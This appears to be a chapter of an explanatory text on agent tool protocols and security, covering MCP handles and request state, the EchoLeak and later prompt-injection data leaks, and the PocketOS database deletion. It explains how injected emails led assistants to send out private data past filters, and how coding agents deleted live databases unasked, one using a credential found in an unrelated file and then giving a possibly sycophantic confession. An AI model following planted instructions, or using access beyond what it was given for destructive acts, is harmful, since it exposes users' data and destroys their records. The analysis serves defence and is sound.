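A handle replaces the session. It is an identifier that the server issues for something it stores. In the maintainers' example, the model calls `create_basket`, and the server returns `bsk_a1b2c3`. To add shoes, the model calls `add_item` with that handle and the product's code. The server uses the handle to find the basket and adds the shoes. When the user is ready to pay, the model calls `checkout` with the same handle.

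The protocol has no special rules for handles, so a server returns `bsk_a1b2c3` as ordinary text and the agent passes it as an argument in the next call. Many services already worked this way. GitHub's server returns a number when an agent creates a pull request (a proposed change to code), and its other tools take that number as an argument.

A session gave an agent exactly one basket, whereas handles let it have several or none, and let it share some things while keeping others separate. Alexander's example is an agent that sends several subagents to shop for one order. They need a common basket, but each needs its own browser so that it doesn't navigate away from a page another is using. Sessions don't allow this, because subagents that share a session share both the basket and the browser, and those with separate sessions share neither. With handles, the main agent gives them all the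 same `basket_id`, and each creates its own `browser_id`.

Because the handle is in the conversation, it also survives a restart if the client saves its chats. The user can reopen the conversation on another device, and the model can continue with the same basket if the server still has it.

The maintainers say handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools, but they give no measurements. The model could copy a handle slightly wrong, or lose it when the harness summarises a long conversation. Alexander replies that current models already copy file paths and commit hashes reliably. Summaries are a harder problem, and Alexander makes the client responsible for preserving the handles. A tool that lists the user's open baskets would let the model recover a lost handle.

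Servers also need to decide when to delete abandoned baskets. Deleting everything at the end of a session was unreliable because clients ended sessions at arbitrary moments or never. Alexander recommends setting an expiry time, such as 24 hours without activity, and including it in the tool's description so that the model has this information. The server should report an expired basket in an error message, so that the model creates a new one instead of repeating the failed call.

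Few developers seem to face a large migration. Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, and 90.0% did not refer to session identifiers in their own code. Another 6.3% had only routine set-up code that developers could delete or leave to an updated library, and 2.5% stored application data by session. The sample excludes private servers and does not weight projects by number of users, so developers of a few heavily used services could still have a lot of work.

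In *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, Vaswani (2026) describes converting an older server and deleting the code that created, looked up and cleaned up sessions. Alexander calls the change breaking, but Vaswani says it isn't, because the new libraries can also answer older clients. Whether it breaks a server depends on whether that server's older clients need sessions. With the compatibility setting, a server answers older clients without giving them a session, so if they need one, it has to run its old code alongside the new.

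### Why a handle isn't permission

A handle appears in chat logs, in instructions to subagents and in anything the user copies out of the conversation. Suppose Ana pastes part of a chat that includes `bsk_a1b2c3` into a message to Ben. If the server accepts the handle alone as permission, Ben's agent can change her order.

The specification therefore calls a handle "a name, not a capability". Hardy's capability also carries the right to use what it names, but a handle is only text, which anyone can copy. So the server should check on every call whether the user making the request may use that basket:

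permitted = check(user, basket_id, action)

The user's identity must come from a login token sent with the request, not from an argument that the model fills in. Similarly, the document's identifier is visible in a Google Docs link, but Google checks the reader's permissions separately.

This check also has to happen on every request because there is no longer a handshake. Hefner and Roth warn that removing the handshake must not create a way around authentication. Sessions had a similar weakness. Alexander reports that the session manager in MCP's Python library looked up sessions by identifier alone, without checking that the same user had created them. Anyone with an account and a leaked session identifier could take over that session.

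Some servers have no user accounts, so they can't check who is calling. Anyone who has the handle can then use it, so the server should make it very hard to guess. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a limited lifetime. A handle such as `cart_user42_2026-03-11` is a poor choice because anyone can guess the one for user 43.

The check restricts the agent only to what the user is permitted to access. In Baig and colleagues' hotel test, for example, the account covered several hotels. If a shop assistant's account can open every customer's basket, an attacker who misleads the agent can get it to use any handle it can find.

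### State that comes back from the client

Some tools need an answer from the user halfway through a call, such as a file tool that asks "Delete 3 files?" Under the old version, the server could send the question over an open connection and wait. Now it ends the request with a result marked `input_required`, containing the question and a string called `requestState`. The client asks the user, then sends the original call again with the answer and the string. Any copy of the server can continue from there, because the string records how far the first copy got. Supabase, a database company whose MCP server already ran without sessions, says this will let its tools ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

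The server's notes pass through the client, which could alter them. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example in which the string records step 1, the files a, b and c, and the operation "delete". A malicious client changes this to step 2 and replaces the files with `/etc/passwd`, a system file. If the server trusts the string, it treats the deletion as already confirmed by the user and deletes the file. The sample string in the release candidate would be easy to alter in this way because it is in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. It decodes to step 1 and the files a, b and c.

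The server can detect changes with an HMAC, a short code that it computes from the state and a secret key k:

tag = HMAC(k, state)

The server sends the tag along with the state. When both come back, it computes the tag again and rejects the request if the two tags don't match. The client doesn't know the key k, so it can't produce a valid tag for altered state. Every copy of the server needs the key. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires such a check whenever the state affects permissions, access to resources or the application's decisions. A server may omit the check only if tampering can cause nothing worse than a failed request.

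A valid tag shows that the state is genuine, but a client could still use it at the wrong time or for the wrong request. The specification therefore recommends including the user, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected state. Even then, a client could submit the same state twice before it expires. If an action must happen only once, such as redeeming a gift card, the server has to record that it has happened. The tag also can't show that a person agreed to anything, because the client supplies the user's answer and could falsify it.

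### When it is safe to repeat a call

If the connection drops during a call to `checkout`, the client can't tell whether the server has already charged the card.

In the old version, a server could number the messages in a reply so that a client could reconnect and collect any it had missed. The July version removes this option. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if the reply stream breaks, the request is lost and the client has to send it again with a new request identifier. The server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but it may already have completed an action such as taking a payment.

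The new design makes repeating a call technically easy, since any copy of the server can receive it. Whether it is safe depends on what the tool does. A repeat is safe if it leaves the world as the first call left it, which programmers call idempotence:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Here x is the state before the call and f is the change that the call makes. The shop's tools differ in this respect:

| Call | Result after one call | Result after a repeat |
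|---|---|---|
| `search("otters")` | A list of results | Another list; nothing else changes |
| `create_basket()` | One empty basket | Two empty baskets, one of which will expire unused |
| `add_item(basket, shoes)` | One pair of shoes | Two pairs |
| `set_quantity(basket, shoes, 1)` | One pair of shoes | One pair |
| `checkout(basket)` | One payment | Two payments, unless the server prevents it |

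The handle can make `checkout` safe to retry. The server marks the basket as paid, and if a second request arrives for the same basket, it returns the first receipt. It has to check and mark the basket in one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies of the server could both read it as unpaid. A tool with no such object can instead use an idempotency key, like the one the accountant's email needed.

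For slow jobs, MCP has an extension called Tasks. The server immediately returns a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress. If the connection drops later, the client can check again without restarting the job. If the first reply is lost, however, the client never receives the identifier. It can't look up the identifier, because the redesigned extension has no request for listing tasks.

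### Browsers and interpreters that stay open

A shopping basket is easy to keep in a database because it is only a list of products, but a running program is much harder to store. A browser has open pages, login cookies and perhaps a half-completed form, while a Python session has variables and loaded data. A tool could discard all this after each call and rebuild it for the next, but rebuilding takes time and can't always recover what was there.

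Suppose `run_python` takes 40 seconds to load a large table of invoices and one second to answer a question about it. Answering n questions takes n × (40 + 1) seconds with a fresh session for each call, and 40 + n seconds with one open session. For ten questions, that is 410 seconds compared with 50.

Rerunning the earlier code to rebuild a session may also give a different result, because the code may have used random numbers or downloaded a page that has since changed. If it sent an email, it will send another. Some state can't be restored, such as an unfinished database transaction (a group of changes that the database applies either together or not at all). If the tool closes its connection halfway through, the database normally discards the whole group, and the agent has to start again. A browser tool can save its cookies and reload the page, but it may lose the text in a form, and the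 website may ask the user to log in again.

The new version of MCP allows tools to keep these programs running. The server can return a `browser_id` in the same way as a `basket_id`, but a live browser runs on one particular machine, so requests with that handle must reach that machine. This still requires sticky routing, but the developer builds it into the application and applies it only to the calls that need it. Alexander acknowledges that gateways that start a separate process for each session need a redesign, not a simple replacement. These gateways made up 0.7% of the sample. The Agentic AI Foundation expects modest updates for most servers that only look things up, and a broader review for those that depend on browser state or long workflows.

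An open program uses memory while it waits, and the server can't reliably detect when the agent has finished with it. The program may also hold an old variable that changes a calculation, or a login that the next task shouldn't have. A new process starts without either, as long as the tool also clears its files. For the original invoice task, which adds three numbers, starting a new Python process for each call would take almost no extra time.

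## EchoLeak: how a read-only assistant could leak data

Tools that only look things up can't delete a file or send an email, but they still need protection because an assistant that uses them can leak data. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. By sending an employee a single email, an outsider could have obtained confidential text from that employee's files and messages, even though Copilot couldn't send email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

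### A stranger's email among private documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions inside Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. When an employee asks about a project, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who has an employee's email address can add to the material it searches by sending a message. CAISI's access table lists an assistant that answers questions from a document collection as read-only in a trusted environment. Copilot belongs in the untrusted row because it searches a mailbox that accepts outside mail.

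Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse the case from public material, without reproducing the attack. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The outsider sends an email containing instructions, with no attachment or malware.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a routine question, and the search returns part of the email along with private documents.
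3. The model follows the instructions. It puts confidential text from its context into a web address and includes that address in its answer as the location of an image.
4. The program that displays the answer loads the image automatically, and the request delivers the confidential text to the outsider's server.

Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email, but Aim's test email came up for questions on various topics.

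Microsoft had protections at several of these steps, and Aim got past all of them. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the email was worded as a request to the employee, which made it hard to distinguish from ordinary work email. Another filter removed outside links from answers but didn't recognise every way of writing one. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request. Copilot can also refer to the emails it used, which might have alerted the employee, but the email's instructions prevented that. As far as Aim knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have stopped the attack.

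### Severity, repair and known harm

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST scored it at 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, shows where they differ. Both organizations rated the attack as easy, with no need for an account or any action by the victim, and as exposing a great deal of confidential information. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity. Neither score includes any loss of service.

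Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. No evidence contradicts this, but customers could hardly have detected a theft, since they would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The assurance therefore depends largely on what Microsoft could see in its own systems.

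Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists flaws similar to EchoLeak in ChatGPT from April 2023, Google Bard from November 2023 and Slack from August 2024, among others. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or could extract only very restricted data, neither of which was true of EchoLeak.

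### How reading becomes sending

A model receives instructions and data in the same context, so an email that matches a question can change what the model does with everything else there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot followed its access rules because it read only what the employee was allowed to read. The outsider had no access to those files but could influence a program that did. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights even when someone with fewer rights starts it. Hardy's compiler also had rights that the user running it lacked.

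The second mechanism is the fetch. As with AgentDojo's `get_webpage`, a request delivers any data in the address to the server's owner, even if the page doesn't exist. In the notation used earlier, a fetch changes w, the world outside the tool, although it appears not to, because it adds a line to the other server's log. A tool that a developer would label as retrieval can therefore also send data out.

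In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer was only text, but the program displaying it made a request that sent confidential text to the outsider. Checking every tool call or reviewing the tool list would have missed the leak, because none of the agent's tools sent the data. A full account of what an agent can affect has to include the software that displays its answers. Willison adds that a link can leak data as an image does if the user clicks on it.

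One possible defence is to let the agent open addresses but not alter them. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT after researchers at the security firm Radware extracted data from Gmail by having the model add it to an address. Radware's Zvika Babo then got around the rule, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes. If an attacker supplies several fixed addresses, the agent's choice among them conveys information. With k addresses, a sequence of n fetches can distinguish

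kⁿ messages

With ten addresses, six fetches are enough to leak any six-digit login code, since there are 10⁶, or a million, possible codes. With two addresses, it takes 20 fetches, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

Data can also leave before a page loads, because a computer must first send out the domain name to look up its numerical address. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*, Check Point Research found that ChatGPT could leak conversations through such lookups, and OpenAI patched the flaw on 20 February 2026.

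### Testing the lethal trifecta

Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot had all three in the private files, the outsider's email and the automatic loading of images. If P, U and E stand for the three properties, the claim is that

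theft through injected instructions requires P and U and E

Removing any one of them should therefore prevent the theft. The invoice company can test this on its own agent.

Suppose first that the agent has no private data and can search only public websites. An instruction hidden on a web page can't make it reveal the company's invoices, but could still make it misreport a price or recommend a fraudulent supplier. Private data is also hard to remove completely, because the conversation itself may be confidential. According to Ravia, EchoLeak could have exposed the chat history and the names of the user and the organisation.

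Another option is to let the agent search only documents written by the company's staff. Outsiders could then no longer plant instructions, but a dishonest employee or someone who took over an employee's account still could. Some leaks don't need an injection. In Baig and colleagues' hotel tests, the agent fetched another hotel's figures after a normal-sounding request. The restriction also makes the agent much less useful, because a large part of office work is answering people outside the company. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which the assistant searches internal sources by default and includes outside email only when the user asks for it. They didn't test this, and a user who asks for a summary of the morning's mail would bring the untrusted text back in.

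The third option is to remove every way for data to leave. The agent can read outside email and private files, but it can't open web pages or send messages, and its answers contain no images or links. An injected instruction can no longer deliver the invoices to a stranger, but it can still change what the agent tells its own user. If an employee asks where to send a payment, a supplier's email could get the agent to answer with the wrong bank account, and the employee would then send the money there. If the agent can also edit files, the email could make it delete records or alter an invoice.

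The four properties, with write permission as the fourth, combine differently for each kind of harm:

| Harm from injected instructions | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Write permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Needed | Needed | Needed | Only if writing is the way out |
| False answer | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Deleted or altered data | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

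The trifecta is thus a good test for data theft but covers few of the other harms. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists seven attacker goals, one of which is leaking data. The others include fraud, running up the operator's computing bill and planting instructions that last into later sessions. The survey also cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers, without a way to send data out.

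Willison advises users who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three properties at once. MCP makes this difficult because each server may look harmless by itself. A single server can also have all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it read in a pull request.

### Comparable leaks in 2026

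According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all of the earlier leaks promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. This leaves the other two properties in place, so an attacker only needs to find another route. The 2026 disclosures include several such routes.

In January, Miggo Security described a leak from Google's Gemini assistant through calendar events. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) explains that the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in many companies' set-ups. Blocking every image and link would not have prevented this, because the leak didn't require Gemini to fetch an address. Google has since fixed the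 flaw.

Untrusted text can arrive without retrieval. Varonis, another security firm, found two flaws in which a genuine Microsoft link contained the instructions. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot opened and followed the instructions as if the user had typed them. One of the flaws, Reprompt, was disclosed in January and affected the consumer version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). One of the consumer version's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so later requests could get past it.

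Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed a similar weakness in the company version in June. As in EchoLeak, the data leaked through the address of an image. Microsoft's filter made such images harmless, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Microsoft has fixed both flaws.

Administrators' settings don't always help either. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Atlassian's assistant Rovo leaked project tickets and internal documents in the security firm's test, despite organisation-level controls on web search. In August, Varonis disclosed another flaw in Copilot, CoSnitch, that could also plant false entries in the assistant's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft has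 patched it.

On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three begin with an outsider's email that gets past Microsoft's injection filter, and each takes a different route out, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains:

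- Copilot put confidential text in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems fetched it.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the text directly to an outside server.

In the second case, the data could leave after the chat had ended, so even a user who watched the conversation closely would have missed it. In the third, the code ran in a sandbox. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that, according to Microsoft's documentation, this sandbox should have blocked outgoing traffic. An assistant that people use mainly for looking things up could therefore also run code, and its safety depended on whether the sandbox enforced that limit. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew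 of no affected customers.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

These disclosures show that leaks were possible but not how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attempts that work. Vendors can answer that training and filters now stop most attacks, and the results for Claude Opus 5 described earlier support this. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with extra filtering, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

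Many systems in use do worse, including the cheaper models in Mellafe Zuvic's tests, which attempted the forbidden action more often than not. Those tests measured attempts, so a permission check or a closed network route could still have prevented harm. They also differ from Gray Swan's test, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

The number of attempts matters most for a determined attacker. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

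1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's 2.0% success rate over 15 attempts implies a success probability p of about 0.13% per attempt. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would then rise to 18% after 150 attempts and 87% after 1,500. But perhaps 2% of the cases have a weakness that almost any attacker finds, and the other 98% have none. Attempts would then not be independent, and more of them would not raise the success rate.

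Results from the specially trained small models described earlier suggest that the truth lies somewhere between. Off-the-shelf attacks on those models succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 71% chance of success within 250 tries, but attackers who kept rewriting their text succeeded in at most 10% of cases. Persistence helped them considerably, but much less than the formula predicts. The comparison is rough because the rewriting attacks were tested on difficult cases.

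An attacker may not have to make those attempts against the victim. Anyone with their own subscription to the same assistant can test emails on it and send only the one that works, so limits on repeated attempts in the victim's account would never be triggered. The ReLeak researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, which reduces the human effort needed for a long search. An attacker can also send the successful email to every employee whose address is public, and needs only one of them to ask Copilot the right question.

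Willison distrusts products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", because in web security that is a failing grade. This is a little harsh, since stopping 95% of careless attacks prevents real harm, and none of the Copilot leaks described here has a publicly known victim. But a company whose mailboxes contain acquisition plans or password-reset links has to expect persistent attackers, for whom a low success rate mostly means making more attempts.

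By contrast, a fixed rule in the surrounding software works the same way whatever an email says. If the program that displays answers never loads outside images, a malicious email that relies on loading one fails every time. But this rule closes only one route. A company would also have to check links, shared calendars, generated documents and the code sandbox, and check again whenever the vendor adds a feature.

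## The PocketOS deletion: an agent that used a credential it found

The leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot required an attacker to plant instructions, but an agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to mislead it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with the hosting company Railway, and a single request to Railway deleted both the database and its backups.

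### From a staging task to an empty disk

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, it went like this:

1. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a login or key.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the storage that holds a program's data. Nobody had asked for this.
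3. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that gives whoever presents it access to a service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent used `curl`, a command-line program that sends web requests, to send Railway the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.
5. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. It was the production volume, which held the live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it.

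The deletion took nine seconds. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account explains how an agent working on staging got the production volume's identifier.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

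Crane wrote in his post that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS was running again on the old backup. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, instead reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway recovered the missing months of data about two days after the deletion. In Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the recovery took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days passed before the repair began.

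### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway published its account a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same request as Crane and agrees that Railway's API, which programs use to send it instructions, carried out the request immediately. The two accounts differ on the token and the backups.

Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, which made every token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. He was right about operations but wrong about environments and resources. A January 2026 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens that work in only one environment, such as staging. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind, which covers everything its owner can access on Railway. He concedes that the process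 for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced an overly broad token.

Railway's *Public API* still describes these tokens by the resources they cover and lists none limited to reading or to editing domains. Customers had asked for one. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, the reply was that a token should inherit the access of the user who creates it. A company could add a second user with few rights and create the token from that account, but few people would think of this when they only want to change a domain.

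Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and tlonny had raised this risk on the forum before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as a datacenter failure, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS could hardly have relied on this, because ten days before the deletion Railway's support bot had told another customer, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, that the company had no snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves.

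Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. Without a reply from Cursor, it is unclear whether those guardrails were active on Crane's computer or, if they were, why they didn't stop the `curl` command.

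### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Much of the press coverage called this a confession.

Crane confirms that nobody had requested the deletion, as the agent's reply said, and that the rules it mentioned match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. The agent's statement "I guessed" is harder to check because it gives a cause. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation so far, which in this case included the deletion, the rules and a question from an unhappy user. The agent could have written much the same text whatever had led to the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they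 tend to write what will please the user.

The wording gives another reason for doubt. The agent opens its reply by quoting "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently from the project's rules, and then says it guessed. It may simply have reworded that rule as an admission.

The session log is better evidence because it records what the agent did at each step, before anyone asked for an explanation. Crane later went through it on camera, and ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* describes the log as showing that the agent found API keys on its own. A log can show that the agent looked for a token and skipped a check. To find out why, researchers would have to rerun the session many times while changing one detail, such as whether the volume had "production" in its name, and count how often the agent deleted it.

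### A key within reach

Nobody gave the agent the token for this task. The token was in a file on the user's computer, the agent could read that file, and Railway accepted the token from whoever presented it. This is ambient access, and here it extended well beyond the computer, because permission to read one file became permission to delete a database on another company's servers. If the agent can read files containing the credentials c₁ to cₙ, then

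reach = Local access ∪ Scope(c₁) ∪ … ∪ Scope(cₙ)

where Scope(c) is everything that credential c allows. Each forgotten key adds to the agent's reach, possibly by more than its owner realises. Crane believed that the scope of this one was editing domains.

Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used authority granted for one purpose to do something else. It wasn't quite a confused deputy, though, because no less privileged party had misled it. Railway's token also wasn't a capability in Hardy's sense, because it covered a whole account and the agent chose the volume in a separate argument.

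The agent's tool list would not have revealed this risk. The agent didn't need a tool called `delete_database`, because an agent with a shell that can run `curl` can call any service for which it finds a key. Crane criticises Railway for promoting its own MCP server to users of coding agents, but this agent never used that server. Abdelwahab replies that the server keeps no tokens on disk, uses short-lived permissions that the user grants in a browser, and has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

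Keeping tokens off the disk would have prevented this sequence. The promise about rogue agents goes too far, because an agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that Railway's built-in agent deleted the database and the disk with its data after he or she asked it to analyse a connection error. Nobody has verified that report.

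### Six barriers

PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, but similar instructions had already failed in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using to test it. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a code freeze, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. Lemkin had built the app and its database on Replit, so the agent already had access to the data and did not need to search for a key. In both cases the rule was only text in the model's context. The six barriers below would have worked even if the model ignored its instructions.

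If the agent could have read only the files it needed for its task, it wouldn't have found the token, and the deletion would have failed. But many sandboxes let an agent read the whole project, and they would have blocked access to the token only if it was stored outside the project folder. Crane says that the file containing the token was unrelated to the task, but doesn't say whether it was in that folder.

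A token limited to editing domains would also have stopped the deletion, but Railway didn't offer one. Its project tokens would have helped only if Crane had chosen the right environment. A staging token couldn't have accessed the production volume. But a company mostly needs custom domains for its live site, so Crane might reasonably have created a production token, and nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a token couldn't delete production data.

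A network allowlist would have blocked the deletion request only if it omitted Railway's address. If the staging task required access to Railway, the address would have been on the list, and Railway uses the same address for staging and production, and for reading and deleting. A filter would have to read the contents of these requests and recognise `volumeDelete`, or the identifier of a production volume, to tell them apart.

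Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent can type a name as easily as it can send a token. A message to the owner's phone would work better. It would have stopped the deletion if Crane had read it and realised which volume it meant. That would have been difficult if the message gave only an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`. Railway also has a reason not to require confirmation every time, because automated deployment scripts use the same API and nobody is there to confirm.

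Delayed deletion would have let the request go through but saved the data. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, and within days of the incident it extended this to the API. PocketOS might still have gone offline for a while, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have reversed it himself. The delay doesn't cover all data loss. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked in *Production Data Loss* for help with a replaced volume, and the reply was that the 48 hours apply to deleted volumes, not wiped ones.

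Separate backups would have reduced the data loss but not prevented it. With daily backups, a deletion at a random moment loses 12 hours of data on average and 24 at most, whereas PocketOS was missing three months of data over the weekend. The backups also have to be stored where the token can't delete them. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide, recommends regular exports to separate storage because only these survive the deletion of a volume or project. But its worked example creates that storage in the customer's own Railway project, where an account token could probably delete it too. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer.

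For PocketOS, the most practical precautions would have been keeping the token out of the agent's files and storing a daily export with another company. Crane could have done both without Railway or Cursor changing anything.

### Reversibility

The 48-hour delay changed a property of `volumeDelete` that its function, state and isolation don't capture. A call is reversible if some later action restores the earlier state:

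undo(f(x)) = x

Here x and f mean the same as in the earlier formula for calls that are safe to repeat, but the property is different. Deleting a volume twice has the same result as deleting it once, so a harness that checked only whether a call is safe to repeat would allow the deletion.

| Call | Safe to repeat? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Add shoes to a basket | No, it adds a second pair | Yes, by removing them |
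| `volumeDelete` before the change | Yes | Only by Railway's staff, from disaster backups |
| `volumeDelete` after the change | Yes | Yes, for 48 hours |
| Send an email | No, it sends a second copy | No |

The two `volumeDelete` rows have the same name and arguments, but Railway changed the service behind them, so a developer can't tell from a tool's schema whether its effects are reversible. Reversibility also has a time limit and depends on who is trying to undo the action. Even a complete undo restores only the state that someone saved. Railway recovered the reservations, but the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday without them.

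### Planarian: saving and restoring an agent's state

Developers can try to make more of an agent's actions reversible by recording enough information to undo them. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for an agent's own computer and some outside services. The system saves "statepoints", versions of the agent's whole working environment that the agent, the harness or the user can return to.

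The local part requires the agent to work in a sandbox, so that it is clear which files and processes belong to the agent. To save a statepoint, Planarian waits for any running tool calls to finish and freezes the sandbox. It then records the files and the memory of running programs, copying only the memory that has changed since the last statepoint. A Python session can therefore resume where it was, with its data still loaded.

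Outside services are harder because most offer no way to save or restore their state. Planarian puts a proxy between the harness and the service's MCP server. When the agent changes a database, the proxy uses the same transaction to save the old contents of the affected rows before the change and record which rows it affected afterwards. The proxy can then reverse the change with a compensating action, which restores the old values or deletes any new rows.

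To roll back, Planarian applies the compensating actions in reverse order and restores the sandbox. If the agent made change f₁ and then f₂, and u₁ and u₂ undo them, then

u₁(u₂(f₂(f₁(x)))) = x

A rollback must undo an agent's actions in reverse order. Suppose an agent changes an invoice from 850 to 900 euros and then deletes it. The rollback must first restore the invoice at 900 euros and then correct it to 850. In the opposite order, the correction would fail because the invoice would not exist yet, and the restored invoice would still show 900 euros.

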